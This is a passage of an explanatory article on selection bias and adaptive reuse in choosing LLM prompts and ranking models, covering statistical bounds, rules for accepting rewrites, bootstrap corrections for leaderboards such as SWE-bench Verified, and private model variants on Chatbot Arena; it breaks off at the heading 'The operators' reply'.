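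It also estimated the effective number of candidates in two ways. The first estimate is a participation ratio, which measures how many independent patterns of right and wrong answers a pool contains. The second is the number of independent candidates that would explain the observed gap between the winner's score and its true accuracy. By both estimates, pools of 105 to 111 prompts behave like only 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones.

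This number is hard to reconcile with the bias of 8.8 points. The standard error of a score on 100 items is at most 5 points. Viakhirev and colleagues prove a bound for independent errors with any distribution, and it implies that even four independent candidates could then inflate the winner's score by at most 6.1 points. If the errors are normal, reaching 8.8 points would take about 16 independent candidates.

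The participation ratio may be part of the explanation, because it doesn't measure the effective number of prompts for selection. For $K$ prompts with equal variances and correlation $\rho$, it is $K/(1+(K-1)\rho^2)$. Suppose 100 prompts are each right half the time, with a correlation of 0.5. Their participation ratio is 3.9, but on 100 items they would produce a bias of 8.9 points, as much as 16 independent prompts. This doesn't explain why the second estimate was also so low. Until someone resolves the conflict, the measured bias is a safer guide than the effective number. The preprint also says that correlation pushes the bias above the textbook case of independent candidates, but for normal errors of a given size, correlation lowers it.

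### Are prompts written by a language model less diverse?

The prompt pools in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* contained handwritten seeds, paraphrases or mutations of existing prompts, and instructions that a language model wrote from scratch. Contrary to the preprint's hypothesis, the model-written prompts were the least diverse on all three tasks. Their effective number was 1.7% to 4.1% of their actual number, compared with 14% to 24% for each of the other two groups.

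If this is right, a developer who asks a model for 100 instructions gets much less variety than would be expected from that many, and those instructions add less selection bias than 100 handwritten ones would.

But group size could explain much of the difference. A group's effective number is at least one, so a group with a share of 1.7% must have nearly 60 prompts or more. That leaves at most about 50 for the other two groups together. The share falls as a group grows, even if its prompts are no more alike. With a correlation of 0.8, the participation ratio is about 1.5 for both a group of 10 and a group of 60, which is 15% of the first and 3% of the second. These shares are close to the reported ones, even though the correlation is the same in both groups. Comparing groups of equal size would show whether model-written prompts are more alike.

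### Replaying a live search

Drawing from a matrix treats the prompts as a fixed list, whereas an optimizer writes new prompts in response to earlier scores. To test whether this difference affects the bias, the preprint ran EvoPromptGA, an optimizer that uses a language model to combine and mutate its best prompts. It then compared the bias of the live run with the bias in replays, which drew the same numbers of prompts and items from the stored matrices. On all three tasks, the live bias was within the range that should contain 90% of the replays.

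The preprint concludes that resampling one matrix can replace repeated live searches. This would save a great deal of computing, but agreement in three cases is modest evidence. Bias varies a lot between runs, so the 90% range may be wide enough to include a moderate extra bias from the feedback between rounds. The test also covers only one optimizer, and others may reuse their items more heavily.

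### Dividing a fixed budget

Scoring $K$ candidate prompts on $n$ items takes $K\times n$ model runs, so a developer with a fixed budget of runs can try more prompts only by scoring each on fewer items. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* computed which split returns the best prompt. On tasks where accuracy was already near its ceiling, the best split put almost the whole budget into items. On a task where better wording had real room to raise accuracy, trying more prompts remained worthwhile even though the pool had few effective candidates.

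The same advice follows from the previous section's formula for a winner's real lead. The table below applies the formula for a budget of 2,000 runs and $v=0.05$, with the lead again measured relative to the average candidate.

| Split | Real lead, prompts differ by 1 point | Overstatement | Real lead, prompts differ by 6 points | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts × 20 items | 0.5 | 12.3 | 11.6 | 8.0 |
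| 20 prompts × 100 items | 0.8 | 3.8 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 prompts × 500 items | 0.7 | 0.7 | 6.1 | 0.2 |

"Differ by" means the standard deviation of the prompts' true accuracies. When it is 1 point, trying 100 prompts is wasteful because 20 items are too few to distinguish them. When it is 6 points, the widest of the three searches finds the best prompt, but that prompt's score on the selection set is also the least trustworthy. A developer who only wants a good prompt may reasonably accept a less trustworthy score, as long as the reported accuracy is measured on other items.

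A wide search can be worthwhile even when the effective number of prompts is small, because that number describes how correlated the prompts' errors are, not how much their true accuracies differ.

The developer also has to decide whether to test all candidates on the same items. Viakhirev and colleagues compared eight configurations of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam benchmark, with 64 items in total. The winner's score was on average 3.1 points above the true accuracy of the best configuration when all eight were tested on the same 64 items, and 18.9 points above it when each was tested on eight items of its own. Shared items gave less bias in all 220 comparisons that were precise enough to judge.

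That comparison holds the number of labelled items fixed, but not the number of model runs. Sharing the 64 items takes eight times as many runs, and part of the improvement comes from testing each candidate on more items. But sharing helps even with the same number of runs, because the error common to all the candidates cancels when they are compared.

### Candidates that nobody counts

All these calculations depend on the number of candidates, $K$, and the number given in a paper or an optimizer's log is often too small. $K$ should include every version whose score on the selection set could have led the developer to keep it. That includes prompts tried by hand before the optimizer started, if the developer looked at their scores on those items, and whole runs abandoned because the results were disappointing. Someone who runs a search over 20 candidates five times and publishes the best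 result has searched 100 candidates.

Settings other than the prompt's wording also add to the number of configurations tried, and their options multiply. The eight configurations on MMLU-Pro came from three choices: two temperatures (the setting that controls how random the model's replies are), prompts with or without five worked examples, and prompts with or without written reasoning. The winner's score was about 3.5 points above its own true accuracy, even though a report might describe this search as testing one model with standard settings. That gap includes the 0.4 points by which the winner's true accuracy fell short of the best configuration's, on average.

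The number of prompts tried grows fastest when developers vary the worked examples. *Hyperband-based Bayesian Optimization for Black-box Prompt* (2024) notes that instructions and examples form a combinatorial set of candidates, because any instruction can go with any selection of examples. The easiest choice to overlook is the parser, the code that extracts the final answer from the model's reply. A developer can try a second parser on saved replies without running the model again, so the attempt doesn't appear in the computing bill.

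Suppose a developer tries every combination of five instructions, three temperatures, three sets of examples and two parsers, for a total of 90 candidates. A paper might mention only the five instructions. With 100 items and $v=0.05$, the expected inflation is 2.6 points for 5 equally good candidates and 5.5 for 90. The real figure may be lower than 5.5, because two parsers often give the same mark and near-duplicate candidates add little inflation. If the developer instead settles one choice at a time, they have fewer combinations to score, but each choice depends on earlier scores, so the formula for a fixed list no longer applies.

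Rerunning the same configuration with different random seeds is also a form of search. Viakhirev and colleagues included a pool of 16 copies of one conventional classifier that differed only in their seed. The copies' true accuracies differed by up to 2.4 points, so some of the best seed's reported gain was real, but most of it was selection bias.

Uncounted attempts matter most when the reported number is small. If a developer reports 100 candidates but tried 1,000, the expected inflation on 100 evaluation items is 7.2 points instead of 5.6. If the developer reports a single prompt but tried ten by hand, the expected inflation is 3.4 points, but a reader would expect none. A rough count is therefore enough for a large automatic search, but omitting even a few attempts can make the score of a supposedly untuned prompt misleading.

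## What changes when the same items are used round after round

The formulas so far assume that the developer wrote every prompt before seeing any scores. Optimizers such as OPRO and GEPA instead work in rounds. They use earlier scores to generate new prompts, then score those prompts on the same items, a practice called adaptive reuse.

Reusing the same items round after round is adaptive only when the scores affect what the developer tries next. If a developer goes through a fixed list of 100 prompts one at a time, keeping the highest scorer so far, the final choice is the top scorer on the list. Its score is inflated by the same amount as if the developer had scored all 100 at once. One way to check whether reuse is adaptive is to ask whether prompt 40 would have had the same wording if the first 39 had scored differently.

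### The worst case

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) studies a general form of the problem. An analyst asks $k$ questions about a random sample of $n$ items, and each answer is an average over the sample, as a prompt's score is. The paper examines how large $k$ can be while all the answers stay close to the truth.

For questions fixed in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that any one average is far off. Adding up that chance over all $k$ questions gives

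$$\Pr\Big[\max_{j\le k}\,|\hat A_j-A_j|>\varepsilon\Big]\;\le\;2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

The worst error therefore grows like $\sqrt{\log k/n}$, which increases very slowly with $k$. With 1,000 items and 100 prompts, there is a 95% chance that every prompt's score is within 6.4 points of its true value. With 10,000 prompts, the margin is 8.0 points.

Hoeffding's inequality applies only to a prompt that doesn't depend on the items. If each of $k$ questions about the same $n$ items may depend on the earlier answers, the worst error can grow like $\sqrt{k/n}$. Dwork and colleagues note that a single adaptive question can produce an error this large if it draws on many earlier answers. To keep the error constant, the number of items must grow in proportion to $k$ instead of $\log k$. Giving every question fresh items would also take a number proportional to $k$, so in the worst case reusing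 the items saves almost no items.

### A majority vote of random guesses

An attack that Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, devised for machine-learning competitions shows how this happens. A participant submits a list of labels and receives only its score. Suppose there are 1,000 items with yes-or-no labels, and the participant knows nothing about them. A slightly stronger version of the attack has three steps:

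1. Submit 100 lists of coin flips and write down their scores.
2. In each list that scored below half, reverse every answer, so that the list now scores above half.
3. For each item, submit the answer that most of the 100 lists give.

The score of a list of coin flips has a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so the best of the 100 lists scores about 54%. After the second step, the lists score 51.3% on average, so each has about a 51.3% chance of being right on any given item. A majority vote of the 100 lists is then right about 60% of the time. On fresh items, the same procedure gives 50%, because the votes on those items are still coin flips.

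For $k$ guesses, the vote's expected score on the reused labels is

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right)\;\approx\;\frac12+\frac1\pi\sqrt{\frac kn},$$

where the approximation holds when $k$ is much smaller than $n$. The table shows the result for 1,000 labels.

| Random guesses | Best single guess | Majority vote | Majority vote on fresh labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.4% | 53% | 50% |
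| 100 | 54.0% | 60% | 50% |
| 400 | 54.7% | 69% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55.1% | 79% | 50% |

The vote combines a little information about the labels from every score, while picking the best guess uses the scores only to find one list. If the participant had fixed 101 lists in advance, the chance of any list's score being ten points off would have been less than one in two million.

Blum and Hardt drop the lists that score below half instead of reversing them. That leaves about 50 lists to vote and a score of about 57%, but the growth rate is the same. In their own experiment, they applied a competition site's usual scoring rule to 4,000 of 12,000 random labels. The vote scored far better than chance on those 4,000 and about 50% on the other 8,000.

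The attack depends on accurate scores. Dwork and colleagues show that adding random noise to each answer lets an analyst safely ask roughly $n^2$ adaptive questions instead of roughly $n$. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) later improved the bounds on how many items such methods need. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no computationally efficient method can go much beyond $n^2$ questions.

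### Why prompt search is usually milder

The attack works because a participant can set the answer to each item separately, whereas a prompt affects all the items at once, through the model. There is usually no way to write a prompt that reverses another prompt's answers, or that gives the majority answer of 100 other prompts on every item. A pipeline that takes a vote over many prompts comes closer to the attack, and so does a long prompt that spells out the answers to particular items.

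Many searches also make little use of the scores. If 100 equally good, unrelated candidates are scored one after another, only about five of them will score higher than all the candidates before them. A program that builds new candidates only from the best one so far therefore gets little information about the items. Blum and Hardt give a similar explanation for why competitions often show little overfitting. A participant who checks only whether a new entry is well above the previous best gets very little information from the scores. OPRO uses the scores of its 20 best instructions, which is more information but still far less than the attack uses.

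### A bound from the length of the prompt

These arguments are informal, but there is also a guarantee that holds however the developer found the prompt. Choose a language model before looking at the items, and let $P(p)$ be the probability that it assigns to the text of prompt $p$. Then allow each possible prompt a share of the 5% error risk in proportion to this probability. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that prompt $p$ scores more than $\varepsilon$ above its true accuracy is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $0.05\,P(p)$ gives

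$$\varepsilon(p)=\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(p)}+\ln\frac{1}{0.05}}{2n}} .$$

The probabilities of all possible prompts add up to at most one, so the total risk is at most 5%. With at least 95% probability, no possible prompt has a score inflated by more than its own $\varepsilon(p)$. The bound covers every prompt a search could return, so it holds whether or not the search was adaptive.

The term $\ln(1/P(p))$ is the prompt's description length in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Short, predictable prompts have low values. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) gives some examples for prompts that detect hate speech. "Does this input contain hate speech?" has a description length of 40 nats, or 27 if the language model first reads a short description of the task. With that description, a 30-word question has a length of 83 nats. At the same rate per word, a 500-word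 prompt would be about 1,400 nats.

| Cost of the prompt | 200 items | 1,000 items | 20,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 nats (a short question) | 29 points | 13 points | 3 points |
| 100 nats (a long sentence) | 51 | 23 | 5 |
| 1,400 nats (a full page) | over 100 | 84 | 19 |

These are upper limits, and typical inflation is much smaller. For a 100-nat prompt, the bound accounts for a search over about $10^{43}$ equally likely candidates. For page-long prompts like the one GEPA wrote for HotpotQA, the bound guarantees almost nothing at ordinary sample sizes.

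A developer can also count the possible outcomes of the search instead of measuring the text, as Blum and Hardt do in one of their proofs. Suppose a program runs for 20 rounds, accepting one of four rewrites or none in each. If it uses the selection set for nothing else, the scores can produce at most $5^{20}$ different sequences of choices. That is 32 nats however long the final prompt is, so with 1,000 items the limit is 13 points.

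### How the bounds compare with real prompts

Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, applied such bounds to CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to short text prompts. They built each class's prompt one token at a time, each time adding the token that most improved accuracy on the training images. The language model LLaMA-7B supplied the probabilities. Their PAC-Bayes bound covers a whole distribution over prompts. For a single prompt, it's almost the same as the formula above, with a small extra term.

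The following results are error rates for the larger of the two CLIP models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain photographs from 10 and 100 classes.

| Images used for the search | Error on those images | Test error | Upper bound on true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, full training set | 2.3% | 2.8% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-100, full training set | 14.2% | 18.0% | 26.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 20 per class | 2.0% | 13.8% | 63.4% |
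| CIFAR-100, 20 per class | 15.6% | 36.7% | 63.7% |

On the full training sets, the bounds are close enough to the test errors to be informative. Akinwande and colleagues also assigned random labels to a growing share of the training images. Training accuracy fell along with test accuracy, showing that the prompts could not fit the random labels, although large neural networks can.

"Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization" concludes that prompt engineering doesn't seem to overfit. Its results with 20 images per class don't support this for small samples, because the test error was 12 and 21 points higher than the error on the images used for the search. The search was unusually wide, with a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens, and the model was CLIP, used as an image classifier, so the results don't show how much a chat model's prompt would overfit. The paper's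 error bounds also assume that CLIP's training data did not include the images used for the search, which nobody outside OpenAI can verify.

Madras and colleagues say that this approach gives no useful limit below about 1,000 items. To make it work with less data, they told the language model what the prompt was for, which lowers the penalty on sensible prompts, and had an optimizer minimize the bound instead of the training error. With Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 160 labelled comments, the search returned "Is this hate speech?", which had a penalty of 17 nats. Its test error was 11.2%, and the bound was 46.8% at 90% confidence. This guarantee is valid but only slightly better than the 50% error expected from random guessing on a yes-or-no task. When the optimizer minimized training error alone, it returned the 30-word question, which had a lower training error (8.7% versus 13.1%) but a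 higher test error (14.1% versus 11.2%). A preference for short prompts may therefore reduce overfitting even where the bound is too loose to report, though one comparison on one dataset is weak evidence.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove upper and lower bounds showing that the number of items has to grow roughly in proportion to the prompt's length. The lower bound implies that a better proof could not remove this requirement in general. They describe their result as the first, to their knowledge, on generalization for prompting, but Akinwande and colleagues had published their bounds three years earlier.

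### Twenty rounds on the same items

The bounds limit what could happen, but experiments are needed to show what usually happens. Hu and Tang's tests of their formula, described earlier, used selection sets newly drawn from stored scores. In another study, Hu and Tang ran the programs as developers normally would, on one selection set throughout. They pre-registered the design and five hypotheses before the first run.

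In each of 20 rounds, the model received its current instruction and four examples of its mistakes, and produced four rewrites. Under the usual rule, called greedy acceptance, the program adopted the best rewrite if it scored higher than the current instruction. The mistakes came from a separate pool of 256 items, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. Hu and Tang ran each version with eight random seeds in four settings and measured true accuracy on 600 held-out items.

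Selecting on 16 items inflated the final instruction's score by 13 to 20 points, depending on the setting. With 256 items, the inflation was 1 to 5 points. The table gives the effect of using 256 items instead of 16, with standard errors.

| Setting | Reduction in inflation | Increase in held-out gain |
|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5-billion-parameter model | 15.9 ± 2.7 points | 10.5 ± 2.6 points |
| TREC, 7-billion-parameter model | 15.3 ± 4.7 | 6.4 ± 0.7 |
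| GSM8K, 1.5-billion-parameter model | 14.7 ± 4.4 | 1.6 ± 2.2 |
| Banking77, 1.5-billion-parameter model | 10.5 ± 4.6 | no planned test |

The reduction on Banking77 narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058). The programs with 16 items on that task reported an average gain of 12.5 points but actually ended 0.6 points below the seed instruction. More items helped the program find better instructions on TREC, where the small model's held-out gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points. GSM8K left little room for improvement, and no version of the program gained more than 3.1 points. A larger selection set therefore makes the score less inflated, but it improves the prompt only on tasks where rewording can raise accuracy.

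The same thing happened when the starting instruction was already good. Hu and Tang restarted a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, from the final instruction of one of its earlier runs. In the four planned runs per task with 16 items, the reported gains were 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, while the held-out changes were −2.2 and 0.0 points.

These results are far from the worst case. Each run scored up to 80 rewrites, and in the later rounds the gain over the seed was overstated by 13.6 points with 16 items and 1.7 with 256. At the noise levels Hu and Tang measured, a single choice among 80 equally good candidates would produce an overstatement of about 7 to 19 points with 16 items and 2 to 5 with 256. The majority-vote attack with 80 guesses would reach 17 points even with 256 labels. The comparison is rough because most of the real rewrites were worse than the incumbent, but it shows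 no sign that feedback between rounds added much to the overstatement expected from choosing among many candidates.

### Lock-in

One reason may be that reusing the items partly limits the damage it causes. The incumbent's lucky score makes every rewrite look worse by comparison, and on reused items that luck carries over from round to round. Suppose the incumbent scores 10 points above its true accuracy on the selection set. A rewrite that is truly 6 points better but has average luck will appear 4 points worse, so the program will reject it. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. Lock-in blocks harmful rewrites as well as good ones, and it is weaker when a rewrite is similar enough to the incumbent to get the same lucky answers.

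The incumbent loses this protection when every round uses fresh items. Suppose all four rewrites are always 3 points worse than the incumbent, and the shared and individual errors both have a standard deviation of 4 points. Under Hu and Tang's model, a rewrite still appears better in about six rounds out of ten. The program loses nearly 2 points per round on average but records a gain each time it accepts a rewrite.

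To look for lock-in, Hu and Tang compared the overstatement of each accepted rewrite with what their model predicts for fresh items.

| Selection items | Accepted in round one: observed / predicted | Accepted against an earlier winner: observed / predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.1 / 9.0 points | 5.2 / 9.7 points |
| 64 | 3.2 / 3.8 | 1.9 / 3.7 |
| 256 | 0.1 / 1.3 | 0.5 / 1.1 |

The scores of rewrites that replaced an earlier winner were overstated by only about half the predicted amount, as lock-in would imply. With 16 items, the overstatement was also smaller than predicted (6.3 points versus 9.6) when the incumbent was still the seed but some rewrites had already been rejected. This is also consistent with lock-in, because a seed that has outscored several rewrites has probably been lucky on those items. But Hu and Tang made these comparisons after seeing the data and didn't vary the incumbent's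 luck directly, so something else could explain the pattern.

There is less evidence that lock-in prevents real improvements. About 14% of the late rewrites had small positive effects on held-out items, and almost none of these replaced the incumbent. But the effects were at most 1.8 points, about one standard error, so many of these rewrites may not have been better. In the one setting where Hu and Tang drew new items every round, the final gain didn't increase, although that test had only three seeds.

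### Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite

If greedy acceptance keeps lucky rewrites, an obvious remedy is to demand stronger evidence. Hu and Tang tested three stricter rules in the pre-registered study:

- The McNemar test looks only at items where exactly one of the two instructions is right. It accepts the rewrite if it wins so many of these that chance would do the same less than 5% of the time.
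- Select-then-confirm picks the best rewrite on one half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half.
- The Bayes gate combines the measured gain with the typical effects of rewrites in a pilot run, and accepts the rewrite if its estimated true gain is positive. It also requires a positive measured gain.

None of them beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 items, final held-out accuracy, averaged over the four settings, was 2.1 ± 1.1 points lower with the Bayes gate than with greedy acceptance, and 1.6 ± 1.2 points lower with select-then-confirm. The McNemar test did worst on TREC, where it finished 7.4 points behind greedy acceptance with the small model and 12.3 points behind with the larger one. The study had an 80% chance of detecting an average improvement of 3.2 points from the Bayes gate, so it doesn't rule out a smaller benefit.

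The McNemar result follows from the size of the selection set. Even with no losses, a rewrite needs at least five wins to pass at the 5% level. On 16 items, that is a measured gain of 31 points, and few real improvements are that large.

The Bayes gate adjusts its threshold to the task. In the pilot runs on TREC with the small model, rewrites after the first round lowered accuracy by 9.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 7.1. If the measurement noise is 8 points and independent between rewrites, a rewrite has to beat the current prompt by about 12 points before it is more likely than not to be a real improvement. The gate's performance depends on the quality of its pilot data. On GSM8K, where the pilot was a single run, it did significantly worse than greedy acceptance.

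The calibrated thresholds improved isolated decisions on fresh items, mainly by accepting fewer rewrites. This advantage may disappear over a whole run because lock-in already makes greedy acceptance accept few rewrites. A strict rule can also block the most valuable step. When Qwen3.5-4B started from a one-sentence seed, the first round produced 90% to 112% of the final gain, so rejecting a good first rewrite could lose more than the strict rule gains in all later rounds.

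### Tests that can stop at any time

In *PACE*, Shawn (2026) argues for anytime-valid tests, which keep their error rate no matter when the developer stops. An ordinary significance test requires the developer to fix the number of items in advance. Checking the result after every item and stopping as soon as it looks significant produces too many false positives. With an anytime-valid test, the developer can check this way, so an obvious improvement can pass after a few items.

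PACE turns the comparison into a betting game with a starting stake of 1. It counts only the items on which the candidate and the incumbent differ. Each win for the candidate multiplies the stake by 1.5, and each loss halves it. PACE accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 20 and rejects it if the items run out first. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the stake doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, by Ville's inequality.

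Shawn tested this on small Qwen2.5 models with 40 reused items. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction, so deleting it was a known, large improvement. Greedy acceptance made about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them failed to raise accuracy on 120 separate items. PACE made only the one useful change in each of the five runs. In a second experiment, no large improvement was available, and the model's replies were sampled at random. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, and the smallest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 points. PACE made fewer than one change per run and kept accuracy near its starting level.

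The experiments support testing changes before accepting them more than they support PACE in particular, since a paired test with a fixed number of items did about as well in both. Hu and Tang's exploratory runs also showed losses under greedy acceptance, but these did not recur in the pre-registered study. Random sampling may explain the difference. If the program samples the incumbent's answers again each round, the incumbent loses some of its earlier luck, and lock-in then provides less protection.

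On small sets, the test accepts only large improvements. A candidate with no losses still needs eight wins, a measured gain of 20 points on 40 items or 50 points on 16. More items don't always help, because the stake tends to shrink unless the candidate wins more than 63% of the disagreements. For example, a candidate that wins on 11% of items and loses on 9% is truly 2 points better, but PACE has less than a one-in-six chance of ever accepting it. If PACE bet a tenth of the stake each time instead of half, it would eventually accept such a candidate, after roughly 3,000 items.

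The one-in-20 guarantee is also too weak for adaptive reuse. It applies to each candidate separately, so 100 worthless candidates could still produce up to five false acceptances on average. It also assumes that each candidate is tested on items that are fresh for it. Hu and Tang point out that the guarantee no longer holds if the best of several rewrites is chosen before testing or if the items are reused across rounds. Shawn says that the theorem doesn't cover how reuse affects later candidates and leaves that question to the experiments.

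## What public leaderboards show about selection and reuse

A public leaderboard ranks systems by their score on one benchmark, so it works like a search that many developers carry out together. Each entry is a candidate, and readers treat the top one as the winner, usually without a held-out set to check its score.

Three effects can make the top score on a public leaderboard too high. Sorting noisy scores moves lucky entries to the top, even if every developer submits only once. Developers can also test several versions in private and publish only the best. Over the years, a field can adapt to one set of public items, because new systems build on whatever scored well before. Resampling the published results is enough to estimate the sorting effect, but those results don't show private testing, and measuring the effect of long reuse requires new items.

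### Sorting 173 entries on 500 tasks

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026; SOTA stands for "state of the art") measures the sorting effect on 14 language-model benchmarks. Its main example is SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software engineering tasks from 12 code repositories. In February 2026, the benchmark's leaderboard had 173 entries, each a model in a particular harness, and two tied for first at 79.2%. The paper estimates that sorting inflated the leaders' scores by 0.9 points, so its best estimate of their true accuracy is 78.3%.

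The adjustment is small for a leaderboard with 173 entries because most are too weak to compete for first place, and those near the top tend to fail on the same tasks. If all the entries were equally good and their errors were independent, the winner's score would be about 4.9 points too high.

The order of the leading entries is much less certain than their scores. In resampled versions of the benchmark, the two leaders came first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third entry 26.4%. Xu and colleagues give each entry an interval that contains at least 80% of its resampled ranks, and group entries whose intervals share a rank. The leading group has 13 entries, or 29 when the intervals are widened to 99%. Both leaders and one other entry in the top seven use the same model, Claude 4.5 Opus, in different harnesses. That other entry scored 76.8%, and the leaderboard results aren't enough to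 tell whether its harness is worse than the leaders'.

During 2025, the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, and seven of these rises were smaller than 0.9 points. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so in those seven cases the new leader solved at most four more tasks than the old one. Suppose the new leader solved 22 tasks that the old one failed, and failed 18 that the old one solved. If the two systems were equally good, the new leader would still do at least this well on those 40 tasks about one time in three.

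The seven advances may still have been real. The old leader's score was inflated too, so the inflation partly cancels out in the difference between the two scores. Xu and colleagues also compare the rises in 2025 with the inflation they estimated for the leaders of February 2026. Comparing each new leader item by item with the one it replaced would be a better test.

### How the bootstrap estimates the inflation

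A bootstrap treats the observed items as a stand-in for the whole task and draws new samples from them. The version that Xu and colleagues use is called m-out-of-N, because each sample has $m$ items, fewer than the benchmark's $N$. It has five steps:

1. Draw $m$ tasks at random from the $N$ tasks, with replacement, so that a task can appear more than once. For $N=500$, their default is $m=268$.
2. Score all the entries on this sample and rank them again.
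3. Take the entry that now ranks first, and subtract its score on the full benchmark from its score on the sample.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by $\sqrt{m/N}$, because scores on fewer tasks are noisier.

In symbols, let $\hat A_j$ be the score of entry $j$ on the full benchmark, $\hat A_j^{(b)}$ its score in sample $b$, and $w_b$ the entry that wins that sample. With $B$ samples, the estimated inflation is

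$$\hat b=\sqrt{\frac mN}\;\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\Big(\hat A^{(b)}_{w_b}-\hat A_{w_b}\Big).$$

A leaderboard's top score is usually too high because the winning entry tends to be one that does better on that sample than it would on others. The difference in step 3 is usually positive for the same reason. The same calculation works for any other rank. Among equally good entries, scores near the bottom are too low on average.

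When a task is drawn, the sample includes every entry's result on it, so the method accounts for entries that fail on the same tasks. A developer with item-level scores for all the prompts in a fixed list could use the method in the same way.

The samples are smaller than the benchmark because an ordinary bootstrap, with $m=N$, corrects too little when a lead is due to luck. Suppose two entries are equally good, but one leads by two points through luck. Every sample comes from the tasks that produced this lead, so the second entry overtakes the first less often than it would on new tasks. Smaller samples add noise, which reduces the effect of the lucky lead, but they also hide real leads, which makes the correction too large.

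Xu and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with two simulated entries that each solve roughly half of 500 tasks. The figures are in percentage points.

| True gap between the entries | Actual inflation of the winner | Correction with 268 tasks | Correction with 41 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.01 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The actual inflation matches the earlier formula for two candidates. The default of 268 tasks corrects slightly too little when the entries are nearly tied and slightly too much when one is clearly better.

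### How well the correction works

To check the method on real data, Xu and colleagues randomly split each benchmark's tasks into two halves. They ranked the entries and computed the correction on one half, then scored the top entry on the other. They repeated this 200 times for each of the 14 benchmarks and averaged the errors within each benchmark. The typical size of the average error was 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. The errors at ranks two to five fell by about half. Half a benchmark has about 1.4 times the inflation of a full one, so 2.38 points overstates the inflation on the published leaderboards.

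In a simulation modelled on SWE-bench Verified, with known true accuracies for every entry, the correction cut the winner's average inflation from 1.41 to 0.21 points. But the typical error on a single leaderboard (the root mean squared error) fell only from 1.97 to 1.55 points. The correction removes most of the bias, but we can't use it to determine how much luck raised a particular winner's score.

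The table shows some of the results for real leaderboards.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Adjusted | Entries in leading group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 71.2% | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
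| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |

The adjustments ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points across the 14 benchmarks and exceeded one point on seven of them. The leading group contained more than one entry on 12 of the benchmarks. As with prompts, having few items matters more than having many candidates. The airline benchmark has only seven entries, but its adjustment is more than three times that of SWE-bench Verified.

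The method assumes that the tasks are independent draws from one population and that the set of entries is fixed. The first assumption is doubtful for SWE-bench Verified, where many tasks come from the same repository. Xu and colleagues therefore tried three ways of resampling, one of which kept tasks from the same repository together. The adjustments ranged from 1.12 to 1.20 points, so the dependence seems to matter little there. Their proof that the correction removes most of the bias on large benchmarks also assumes that entries fall into groups of exactly equal accuracy, with clear gaps between them. They describe this assumption as an idealization.

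Because the bootstrap uses a fixed set of entries, it does not capture two of the three effects: developers testing versions they never submitted, and tuning on the benchmark's tasks. Xu and colleagues list both as possible sources of further bias.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena, is a leaderboard based on votes. A user enters a prompt, sees replies from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model $i$ beats model $j$ depends on the difference between their scores $\beta_i$ and $\beta_j$:

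$$\Pr(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(\beta_j-\beta_i)/400}} .$$

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the votes, and a lead of 11 points means winning 51.6%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of their models on the site and published only the one they preferred. From January to March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Another 16 on the site's leaderboard for image tasks brought Meta's total to 43. The researchers found none from academic laboratories. Most of them worked at Cohere, which also competes on the site, and they disclose this in the paper.

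Singh and colleagues couldn't see the scores of other companies' private variants, so they used simulations to estimate the benefit of choosing the best of several variants. They drew variants from a family with an average score of 1200 and recorded the best score as the number of variants grew. They give the result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. In a second simulation, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because the weaker family's developer could choose from several variants while the other developer submitted only one.

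They also ran an experiment on the site itself. Two identical copies of a small Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 20 points each way, so a 17-point gap is ordinary noise. With that much noise, a developer who submits two identical copies and keeps the better score should expect to gain about 6 points. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Some of that gap may be a real difference in quality.

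### The operators' reply

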